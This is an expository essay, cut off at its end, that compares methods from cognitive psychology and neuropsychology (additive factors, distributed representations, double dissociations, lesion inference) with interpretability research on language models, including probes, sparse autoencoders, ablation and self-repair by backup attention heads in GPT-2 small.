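Kim and Lim calculated these terms for seven models from three families, using saved copies from different points in training. In Pythia 6.9B, the six-layer term rose from 0.02 before training to 1.40 after 64,000 training steps, the latest copy they used. This table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B, and the last two columns show how many times larger the model's perplexity became after each kind of deletion.

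| Layers | Joint term before training | After 64,000 steps | Joint term deleted | Random vector deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 809 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 63 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1,472 | 162 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1,253 | 898 |

Before training, the joint term shrank with each extra layer, as expected if only short paths mattered, but after training it no longer did. The terms grew in all seven models, though by different amounts. In a model called Amber, the six-layer term reached only 0.37.

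Kim and Lim tested whether the joint terms matter to the model's output by subtracting each one from the residual stream just after the last layer involved, then running the rest of the network. In the example with single numbers, this changes 12 to 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3, as if each layer had received only the original input. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the joint term did more harm in all 35 cases, which covered seven models and groups of two to six layers. In Pythia 6.9B, subtracting the joint term for three layers increased perplexity from 19.3 to about 15,600, while subtracting the random vector doubled it.

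This shows that the model uses the joint terms, but the test is easy to pass because Pythia 6.9B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction in a space that large is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses. A stricter test would delete a vector of the same length from the layers' separate contributions. The margins were also sometimes small. For groups of four layers in Amber, deleting the joint term multiplied perplexity by 1.1, while deleting the random vector multiplied it by 1.04.

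### The same contrast applied to times and to results

Kim and Lim's formula for two layers has the same form as the interaction contrast in Sternberg's additive-factors method. But Sternberg applied the contrast to reaction times, whereas Kim and Lim apply it to the layers' outputs, which changes what a researcher can infer from it.

The second layer in the example turns h into h + 3h, or 4h. So the two layers do the same calculation as a person who starts with 1, adds 2 and multiplies the result by 4. If the addition takes the person one second and the multiplication takes two, then doing both steps takes 3 seconds, only the first takes 1, only the second takes 2 and neither takes 0. The contrast for the times is therefore 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. The contrast for the results is still 6, even though the person finished the first step before starting the second. Both figures are correct, and they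 differ because the multiplication takes equally long whatever the number is, while its result depends on the number.

Sternberg took an interaction in reaction times as evidence that two factors affect the same stage. In a transformer, however, a non-zero joint term isn't evidence against separate stages, because a pipeline whose later steps use earlier results should produce one. A joint term of zero would be harder to reconcile with a pipeline, because it would mean that the later layer adds the same thing whether or not the earlier one has run. Researchers can't use a transformer's timing instead, because a standard layer performs the same number of operations on any text of a given length.

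Removing a layer is also more like Donders's subtraction than Sternberg's method of making a mental step harder. Donders's method assumes that adding a step leaves the others unchanged, and U measures how badly that assumption fails for the contents of the residual stream. In the example, the first layer adds only 2, but deleting it lowers the final result from 12 to 4. A researcher who attributed the whole drop of 8 to the first layer would be including the 6 that the second layer added in response to it.

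A nonzero joint term doesn't show that two functions must run in a particular order either. If one layer doubles its input and another multiplies it by 4, an input of 1 becomes 8 in either order, yet the joint term is 8 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 3. Layers can therefore depend on each other and still be swapped without harm, so the results of Lad and colleagues' swaps are compatible with strong joint computation.

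### How a model can survive the loss of a layer

Both teams studied Pythia 6.9B, which can usually lose one middle layer without much damage but depends heavily on what its layers do together. This is partly because joint computation is stronger in some layers than in others. Kim and Lim found that training concentrated joint computation in the layers shortly after the start of the network in Pythia 410M. In Pythia 6.9B, removing layers 3 to 6 increased perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146, whereas removing layers 22 to 25 increased it only to about 40. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the second half depend less on one another. A pipeline may therefore describe the early layers reasonably well, while an ensemble may better describe the later ones.

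Two layers can also do the same job. Suppose the input is 1 and the first layer adds 2. The second layer adds 2 only if the first has not already done so. The output is 3 with both layers or with either one alone, so deleting one layer doesn't change it, but deleting both reduces it to 1. The joint term is 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2, which is negative because the layers overlap. It was +6 in the earlier example, where the second layer built on the first.

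Kim and Lim's normalised measure can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the length of U, and their deletion test can't either. Subtracting −2 from 3 gives 5, as if both layers had added their 2, and that might disrupt later layers as much as a missing result would. The growth of joint terms during training could therefore come partly from layers learning to compensate for one another, as well as from layers learning to build on one another's results.

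*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) distinguishes components that overlap from components that only supply one another by measuring how much ablating (deleting) them harms a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Ablating MLP1, the second of the model's twelve MLPs (numbering starts at MLP0), lowered the model's preference for correct years by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. If one MLP only supplied the other with input, ablating both should lower the preference by less than the sum, 0.891, because removing the supplier already disables part of the other's work. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the two overlap, and testing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect.

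This evidence covers one small model and one task, but even here the relationships between MLPs are mixed. MLP2 also overlaps with MLP3, while MLP0 appears to supply input to each of the other three. MLP1 would be especially hard to represent in a diagram that gave each MLP its own step, because it supplies input to MLP3 and shares a function with MLP2.

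## Information that is spread out and readable in many places

In 1986 the parallel distributed processing group, which included McClelland, proposed that functions in the mind share parts on a much finer scale than two MLPs with overlapping jobs do. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways a network of simple units can represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

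Suppose four units represent two apes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one:

- chimpanzee: 1, 1, 1, 0
- gorilla: 1, 1, 0, 1

Units 1 and 2 are active for both apes, and in a larger network units 3 and 4 would also help to represent other animals. Each unit has a connection to an output that means "likes onions". The connection strengths start at zero, and the output is the sum of the strengths from the active units. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it strengthens the connection from every active unit, say by 0.3. The output is now 0.9 for chimpanzees and 0.6 for gorillas. The network has generalised to gorillas without learning anything about them, in a similar way to how people generalise.

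If the network then learns that gorillas dislike onions, and is trained on both facts until it outputs 1 for chimpanzees and 0 for gorillas, the four strengths settle at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4. Neither fact has a location of its own. Deleting unit 1 lowers the output for chimpanzees to 0.8 and the output for gorillas to −0.2, which slightly distorts both facts but erases neither.

Box-and-arrow models can still be accurate when information is spread out. Hinton and colleagues placed their distributed patterns inside localised modules, with mental images in one and sentence structures in another. A box-and-arrow diagram may therefore be right about the modules and go wrong only when a psychologist divides the boxes until each holds a single fact or rule.

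### Two tasks with one mechanism

Psychologists also used to put processes in separate boxes because they seemed to differ in kind. In the Stroop task, people name a colour about 100 milliseconds more slowly when the word conflicts with it, but a conflicting colour hardly affects how fast they read the word. The usual explanation was that reading is automatic and needs no attention, while naming colours is controlled and needs attention. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland reproduced these results with a single mechanism in *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (1990).

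Their network has one pathway for colours and another for words, and both lead to the same output units. Activation builds up gradually, as in McClelland's cascade model. The pathways differ only in practice: the network trained on words about ten times as often as on colours, so its word connections became stronger. Attention to one task cancels a negative input of −4 that otherwise keeps that pathway's intermediate units quiet. If x is the total input to such a unit, its activation is

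1 / (1 + e^(−x))

After training, the connection to the intermediate unit has a strength of 2.63 for a word and 2.20 for a colour. When the word is irrelevant to the task, x is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and the activation is 0.20, compared with −1.80 and 0.14 for an irrelevant colour. The word pathway also has stronger connections to the output, so an irrelevant word affects the response more than an irrelevant colour does.

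Cohen and colleagues also drew on a 1988 experiment in which Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call shapes by the names of colours. At first, a shape's colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the colour. By the usual tests, this made colour naming the automatic process. After 20 days of practice, the interference was reversed. The same process can therefore count as controlled when paired with one task and automatic when paired with another, so it doesn't belong permanently to either category.

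The network is weaker evidence against separate pathways, because it has two. It also uses one unit for each colour and word, so it isn't an example of distributed representation, though Cohen and colleagues say that early tests with distributed patterns gave similar results. When a colour appears well before the word, it slightly affects the network's reading but not people's.

### Whether a spread-out pattern can have structure

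The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn believed such networks lacked something essential to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts are expressions in a mental language, built from parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A single rule can then derive P from any expression of the form "P and Q". In a network, a unit that stands for "A and B" might excite a unit that stands for A, but the first unit doesn't contain the second, and wiring up this inference doesn't provide the inference from "C and D" to C. Spreading each representation over many units doesn't solve the problem, because the parts of a pattern need not mean anything.

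The four-unit network illustrates the difficulty. It could represent "chimpanzees chase gorillas" by adding the two patterns, which gives 2, 2, 1, 1. But "gorillas chase chimpanzees" gives the same sum. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, proposed multiplying each pattern by a second one that represents its role. Let the chaser's role be (1, 1) and the role of the one chased be (1, −1). The network now needs two rows of four units. The first row holds the sum of the two apes' patterns, and the second holds the chaser's pattern minus the other's:

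| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees chase gorillas | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| Gorillas chase chimpanzees | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |

The sentences now differ. Adding the two rows and halving the result recovers the chaser, which is 1, 1, 1, 0 in the first sentence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that they thought the network's internal states would then belong to neurology and be irrelevant to psychology. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, tried to show that a network could use structure without working like a symbol system. One network compressed sentences such as "John loves Michael" into 13 numbers. A second learned to convert those numbers into the ones for "Michael is loved by John" without first extracting the words. After training on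 75 pairs, it correctly converted all 50 remaining active sentences. The test was narrow because every sentence had the same form and the compressing network had already trained on the full set.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds always are. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that general-purpose networks neither behave systematically nor explain why minds do. The first claim seems too strong for current language models, which handle "the girl loves John" as readily as "John loves the girl". The second is more convincing, because nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that ability, so the explanation must lie largely in training.

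### Information that is present but perhaps unused

Chalmers ran his experiment partly to answer the doubt that a network can use the sentence structure its patterns contain. The same doubt applies to anything a classifier reads from a brain or a model. Information is decodable if an outside observer can extract it, but the system uses it only if it affects what the system does.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise neuroscientists who treat decodable information as strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. In brain scans, classifiers can decode the direction of a moving image better from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than from a later area called MT+. But most cells in MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. The classifiers seem to rely on a bias in the early areas' responses that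 has little to do with how cells there encode motion.

An object's category can be read from brain activity even outside the visual areas. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* reports that classifiers using recordings from patients' prefrontal cortex scored 84 per cent at distinguishing pairs of categories, where chance is 50 per cent.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for places in the brain where decodable information might guide a decision. They trained classifiers to tell animate objects from inanimate ones using activity at individual locations. A classifier draws a boundary between the categories, and an object close to the boundary is ambiguous. If the brain relies on similar information, people should categorise that object more slowly. In one set of scans, the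 category was readable at 11,745 locations, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects at only 6,410. In another, which covered the whole brain, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. Grootswagers and colleagues point out that even these matches don't establish a causal link. The reaction times also came from people who weren't in the scanner.

### Why a probe's peak can mislead

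In a language model, researchers can change the information and see what happens. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method that Elazar and colleagues used in 2021. They found the direction along which a probe reads a property, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If d is that direction, as a vector of length 1, removing it turns the activation vector h into

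h − (h · d) d

If performance stays the same, the model probably wasn't using what the probe read, at least in that form.

Some experiments find that information is readable in layers far from those where it has an effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model inferred how expert its conversation partner was. Probes read this best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change did affect the output when made past the network's midpoint, starting near layer 36, even though probes could read little in those layers. The corpus was small, so the exact layers are uncertain. The early change may fail because later layers infer the partner's expertise again from the rest of the text and override it.

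Activations can also affect a model's answer where the relevant information is hard to read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read at positions that contained objects, but altering the activations there changed the answer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read at those positions, but altering the activations had no effect on the answer, apparently because attention no longer carried the information to the output position.

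Because layers share a residual stream, a probe's accuracy can peak at a layer that neither computes nor uses the information being probed. Suppose that layer 3 records whether the subject of a sentence is plural, by adding 1 along some direction for plural and −1 for singular, and that later layers do not change this signal. Suppose also that the stream's other contents add normally distributed noise along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1 at layer 3, 0.5 at layer 8, after the layers in between have cancelled some of it, and 0.6 at layer 15. A probe that reads this direction will be right 84 per cent of the time at layer 3, 98 per cent at layer 8 and 95 per cent at layer 15. Accuracy peaks at layer 8, although layer 3 computed whether the subject was plural and an attention head in layer 15 may be the first to use that information.

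The spread of information across layers weakens the case for the second of Lad and colleagues' four stages. That case relies on a word-meaning probe whose accuracy peaks near the middle of the network. The peak shows where the meaning is easiest to read, but the network may work out the meaning in other layers and use it in still others.

Peaks also depend on what the probe has to distinguish. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), two closely related grammatical contrasts peaked at different layers in all 13 models. But the effects of activation patching in that study were concentrated near the layer where the readable effect was strongest, so a peak can still be a sensible place to start. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), another study of syntax, pushing activations along the direction a probe had found never changed the model's answers at any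 strength the researchers tried, but patching whole activations at particular layers did.

### More features than neurons

Anyone who wants to list what a layer represents faces a further problem. A network can represent more features, such as "plural" or "written in French", than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are usually present at once. For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

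- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of the two neurons responds to more than one feature, but a later layer can still read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the errors. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5 for each of them and −1 for C, which is still correct but weaker. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

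Researchers try to untangle such features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list, or dictionary, of directions. The aim is to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

The resulting list of features isn't unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries trained on the same data from the same model that differed only in their random starting values. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across dictionaries of 131,000 features for one MLP in Llama 3 8B. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, and that many features in larger dictionaries are combinations of features from smaller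 ones. So a bigger dictionary doesn't simply get closer to a complete list of basic features.

The disagreement between dictionaries may matter less than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear account for most of a dictionary's ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The features that don't reappear often describe the same small region of the activation space in different ways. For example, one dictionary might describe the vector (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and another as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but they have no feature in common.

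Dictionaries can still help to show what a probe has found. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B, similar to the probes that safety researchers train to detect deception. They found that the probe picked up some information the model used, along with much that it didn't. When they ranked the model's features by alignment with the probe and by how much the model used them, the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed 6 per cent, and ablating random features changed 1 per cent.

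### What experiments can establish about a mechanism

Networks that behave alike can compute in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks that tracked, with perfect accuracy, whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. They used activation patching to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network. With a required success rate of 90 per cent, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

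Language models also varied in how they completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, whereas five models with the same design needed two.

He and colleagues also proved a general limit on what experiments can establish. A claim such as "two heads are enough" is true of some possible mechanisms and false of others. Let D* be the information that each trial provides, on average, for telling the real mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false, if the experimenter chooses the best mix of trials. An experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, and wants to be sure of establishing it when it is true, needs on average at least

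log(1/α) / D*

trials. For an α of 0.05, the logarithm is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 requires at least 300 trials.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can distinguish two mechanisms, because they give identical results in every experiment available. Serial and parallel systems can do this when psychologists measure only reaction times. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a strictly feed-forward one whose outputs matched exactly at the moment of response. Inputs and outputs at that moment were not enough to distinguish the networks, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

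For claims about how many heads are enough, halving the margin by which the best set exceeds the required success rate roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Even so, in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the team established 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that it tested. Each claim is only that a set of a certain size carries the answer to one task in one model, and doesn't cover what each head does.

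Descriptions of functions may carry over between models better than lists of attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. This favours staged accounts, which mostly describe functions.

### Single units that matter

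A network that spreads information across many units can still have single units with a clear meaning and a real effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by David Bau and colleagues, who found units that responded to recognisable concepts and changed a network's behaviour when manipulated. Researchers have also reported neurons in language models that seem to encode a true-or-false judgement.

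In some networks, however, how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. In the prefrontal cortex, information about a task remains readable even when researchers exclude every neuron that responds selectively to it. Researchers have to intervene on units to find the ones that matter, and sometimes there are very few. He and colleagues compared five models with GPT-2 small. Each of the five has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs, and in each model exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer.

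## What removing a part shows about what it did

Strokes, infections and head injuries sometimes destroy part of a person's brain. Neuropsychologists infer the components of a healthy mind from what these patients can and can't do, and many of the boxes in box-and-arrow models came from this kind of evidence. The inference depends on how the surviving parts behave after the damage, and the same is true when researchers ablate parts of a language model.

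### Inferring boxes from brain damage

A person with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run. Running could demand more of the same knee, so this doesn't show that walking and running depend on different parts of the body. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) uses this example to explain the weakness of a single dissociation, in which a patient does much worse on one task than on another. Neuropsychologists put more weight on a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite patterns of loss.

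Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two well-known patients with contrasting reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every invented non-word, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest non-words. The usual explanation, based on the dual-route model, is that KT had lost the route that looks up whole words and WB had lost the route that converts letters to sounds by rule. Other models also fit. Bullinaria notes that the components could work one after the other instead of side by side, and that a single network trained on both regular and irregular words learns to read both.

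Some apparent double dissociations don't require two components. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 80 per cent on task 1 and 60 per cent on task 2, while a severely injured patient scores 20 and 40 per cent. Each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both. A single resource could explain this if task 1 is easier for a healthy person but performance on it falls faster as the resource shrinks. That explanation doesn't fit KT and WB, because WB was better than KT at irregular words but worse at non-words.

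Even a clear double dissociation supports separate boxes only if damage to one leaves the others working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general, using three disorders that networks of interacting units could explain without it. If KT's rule-based route had changed after the injury, for example, KT's scores would not show what that route does in a healthy reader.

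### Farah's three simulations

Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things. One, JBR, could identify 90 per cent of nonliving things in colour pictures but only 6 per cent of living things. JBR could explain that a compass shows which direction you are going, but had no idea what a parrot was. Another patient, VER, had the opposite problem. When asked to point to the picture that matched a spoken word, VER was right for 86 per cent of animals and only 63 per cent of objects. The locality assumption makes it natural to conclude that the brain has one store for living things and another for nonliving things.

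In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) tested an alternative from Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues, who had proposed that the brain might keep visual knowledge in one place and functional knowledge, about what things do or are for, in another. People tell a leopard from similar animals mostly by its appearance, so damage to visual knowledge would mainly affect living things. Farah and McClelland had 42 students read dictionary definitions, with half underlining words about appearance and half underlining words about function. The students found 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one in the definitions of living things, compared with 1.4 in the definitions of nonliving things.

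One problem with this explanation is that patients who have trouble with living things often lose functional knowledge about them as well. One patient could identify only 58 per cent of animals from easy descriptions that didn't mention their appearance. If the damage had affected only visual knowledge and everything else still worked as before, the patient should still have known these facts.

Farah and McClelland solved the problem with a network whose units support one another. As a simplified example, suppose a sheep has eight visual units and one functional unit, a hammer has six visual units and four functional ones, and a unit stays active only if at least five others for the same thing are active. If half the visual units are destroyed, the sheep's functional unit has only four others left to support it, so it becomes inactive even though it is undamaged. Each of the hammer's functional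 units still has three visual and three functional units supporting it, so they all stay active. When Farah and McClelland damaged the visual part of their network, it did worse on living things, including their functions, than on nonliving things. When they damaged the functional part, it did worse on nonliving things.

Farah's next case was a disorder of attention. Patients with damage to one parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, are slow to notice something on the side opposite the damage if a cue has just drawn their attention to the other side. Michael Posner and his colleagues had inferred that the damaged region contains a mechanism for disengaging attention. Farah, Jonathan Cohen and Richard Romero built a network without one, in which units for the left and right compete for attention by suppressing each other. After damage to one side, the intact side faces so little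 competition that attention is slow to leave it.

The third case was face recognition. Some patients can't say whose face they are looking at, yet they learn to pair the face with its real name faster than with a wrong one. Psychologists had suggested that face recognition still works in these patients but has lost its connection to conscious awareness. Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera damaged the recognition part of a network itself, and enough knowledge survived to speed up relearning. Suppose a patient can say a name only when its activation reaches 0.6, and after the damage a familiar face activates the right name to 0.4 and a wrong one to 0.1. The patient can't name the face, but activation has to rise by only 0.2 to relearn the right name, compared with 0.5 to learn the wrong one.

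A simulation can show that an explanation works without showing that the brain works that way. Farah's explanations have the advantage of needing fewer special parts, since none requires a store for animals, a disengaging mechanism or a separate system for awareness. But they still use boxes. Farah and McClelland's network separates visual from functional knowledge, and damage to either affects mainly one category.

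### Opposite deficits from one network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, went further and produced opposite deficits in reading abstract and concrete words in a network with no separate component for either. He had in mind the patients CAV, who could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, and PW, who could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. Plaut's network converted the spelling of 40 words into meanings and the meanings into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped them settle on the right meaning.

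Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the clean-up units could correct them more effectively. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words therefore depended less on the connections from spelling. When Plaut removed some of those connections, the initial meanings of all words were incomplete. The clean-up units restored many of the concrete ones, so the network lost mainly abstract words. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, concrete words were impaired more because they relied more on those units. A neuropsychologist who saw both results might have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

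Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network with no clean-up or intermediate units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and damaged the copies at random. At every level of damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. So the same kind of damage could produce either deficit. However, they counted a copy as showing a deficit if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference, which is a low standard. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired concrete words more, which suggests even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

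Random variation matters because neuropsychologists tend to study unusual patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network are just the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose 200 patients have equivalent damage, and the difference between their scores on two tasks is normally distributed around zero. Four or five will be more than two standard deviations better at the first task, and another four or five will be that much better at the second. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, readers will see a double dissociation. Plaut's results led him to a similar warning about single-patient studies.

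Bullinaria thinks networks produce these effects less easily than such examples suggest. He and Nick Chater damaged networks that had learned both regular and irregular items. In large networks, the irregular items always failed first. The opposite pattern appeared only in small networks, where a single unit could have so much influence that it acted as a module. Plaut's intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so some of the differences between his individual lesions may be due to the network's small size. But Bullinaria accepts Plaut's main result, that the two places Plaut damaged contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. In Bullinaria's view, the only disagreement is over whether to call those places modules.

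He also found an exception to his rule. When irregular items are much more frequent in training than regular ones, damage throughout a distributed network can produce a real double dissociation. Irregular words tend to be more common in natural languages, so researchers who compare the two have to control for frequency.

Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to discover the structure of the mind, and that psychologists must judge each case on its merits. That seems right, and the same is true of additive reaction times.

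### What it means for the other parts to work as before

Farah wanted to replace the locality assumption with the view that processing is graded, distributed and interactive. Some commentators accepted her arguments against locality but replied that these gave no reason to believe in distributed representations. They added that many neuropsychologists had already stopped assuming locality. The sheep and hammer example supports the first reply, because each feature had its own unit and undamaged units still became inactive. So does the network that Mike Burton and his colleagues used in 1991 to explain hidden face recognition, which had a single unit for each familiar person. Interaction between the parts is enough to undermine locality, whether or not the parts use distributed patterns.

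Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, disagreed with Farah about what such networks put in doubt. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, complained that Farah had not defined the issues rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate her claims.

The complaint has some force, because "works as before" can mean either following the same rule or producing the same output. After the damage, the sheep's functional unit still follows the same rule, which is to stay active if at least five others are active, but its output changes because its input has changed. The example therefore violates locality only if locality requires surviving parts to keep producing the same output. Neuropsychologists need something close to that requirement when they read a patient's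 remaining abilities as the normal output of the surviving parts.

*Neuropsychological inference using a microphrenological approach does not need a locality assumption* (Crusio, 1997) agreed with Farah on anatomical grounds. The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex send signals to each other, so damage to one would change how the other works. Crusio recommended studying healthy people instead. For example, a scanner could show whether activity changes when a question is about a living thing or when it is about appearance. This avoids assumptions about damage, but a region can be active without contributing to the answer.

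### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case of compensation in a language model concerns sentences like the one about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to". In 2023 Kevin Wang and his colleagues described how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with the right name, "Mary" in this case, a task they called indirect object identification. They identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that information to keep later heads from attending to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and raise its score, while two negative name movers lower it.

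*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This margin averages 2.57. At that margin, "Mary" is about 13 times (e^2.57) as likely as "John". Removing the three name movers reduces the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, at which "Mary" is still about 10 times as likely.

Wang's team also found eight backup name movers. When the main ones are missing, the backups' combined direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68, so someone who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the main ones hardly matter. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. GPT-2 small's overlapping MLPs showed the same pattern in the task about years.

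Researchers call this self-repair, though the model's weights don't change. Later heads still apply the same rules, but to a residual stream that now lacks the name movers' contribution. Some of the effect can come from normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to 8, everything that remains counts for 1.25 times as much. Normalisation isn't the main cause here, because the backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance when Gong and colleagues prevented the rescaling.

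### Ranking heads by how much their importance grows

Wang's team found the backups by studying one task closely. Gong and colleagues propose a general method, conditional co-ablation, that starts from a set of components the researcher already knows about. They ablate each other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known set, and calculate

score = effect after removing the known set − effect in the intact model

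The effect measures how much the ablation changes the model's predictions. A head's score is the difference between its effects in the two conditions, so a head with effects of 2.0 and 0.1 scores 1.9. A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions or in neither.

They also prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. A small example is enough to show why. Let s be what the main component writes, and suppose the backup adds

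max(0, 1 − s)

In the intact model, s is 2, so the backup adds nothing. Deleting the backup therefore changes nothing, and small changes to s don't change what the backup adds. An irrelevant component that always adds zero would give the same results. But when the researcher removes the main component, s falls to 0 and the backup adds 1, while the irrelevant component still adds nothing.

The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that GPT-2 small's backups are an example of it. They contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they aren't completely dormant.

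On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the known set. Their score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5 per cent, and methods that used only the model after the name movers were removed reached at most 76.7 per cent. To test whether other damage would give the same result, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disrupted the model about as much. When they removed the 16 best-matched sets instead of the name movers, the figure for finding the backups fell to about 40 per cent.

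Agreement with an earlier list doesn't show that the heads do the repairing, so Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test. They removed the name movers and froze other heads at the outputs they had produced in the intact model, so that those heads could not compensate. Freezing the eight documented backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight highest-ranked heads reduced it by 0.90, so the method seems to have found some repair not covered by the documented list. Freezing the documented backups should cancel a direct contribution of 1.11, but the margin fell by only 0.57, probably because other components compensated for about half of the loss.

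The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The team tested twelve further cases, covering four kinds of head, and the scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of them. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. In all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family, the heads the method picked improved an incomplete circuit more than random heads did, but they improved it more than heads picked by a simpler method in only five.

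### Compensation as a standing opposition

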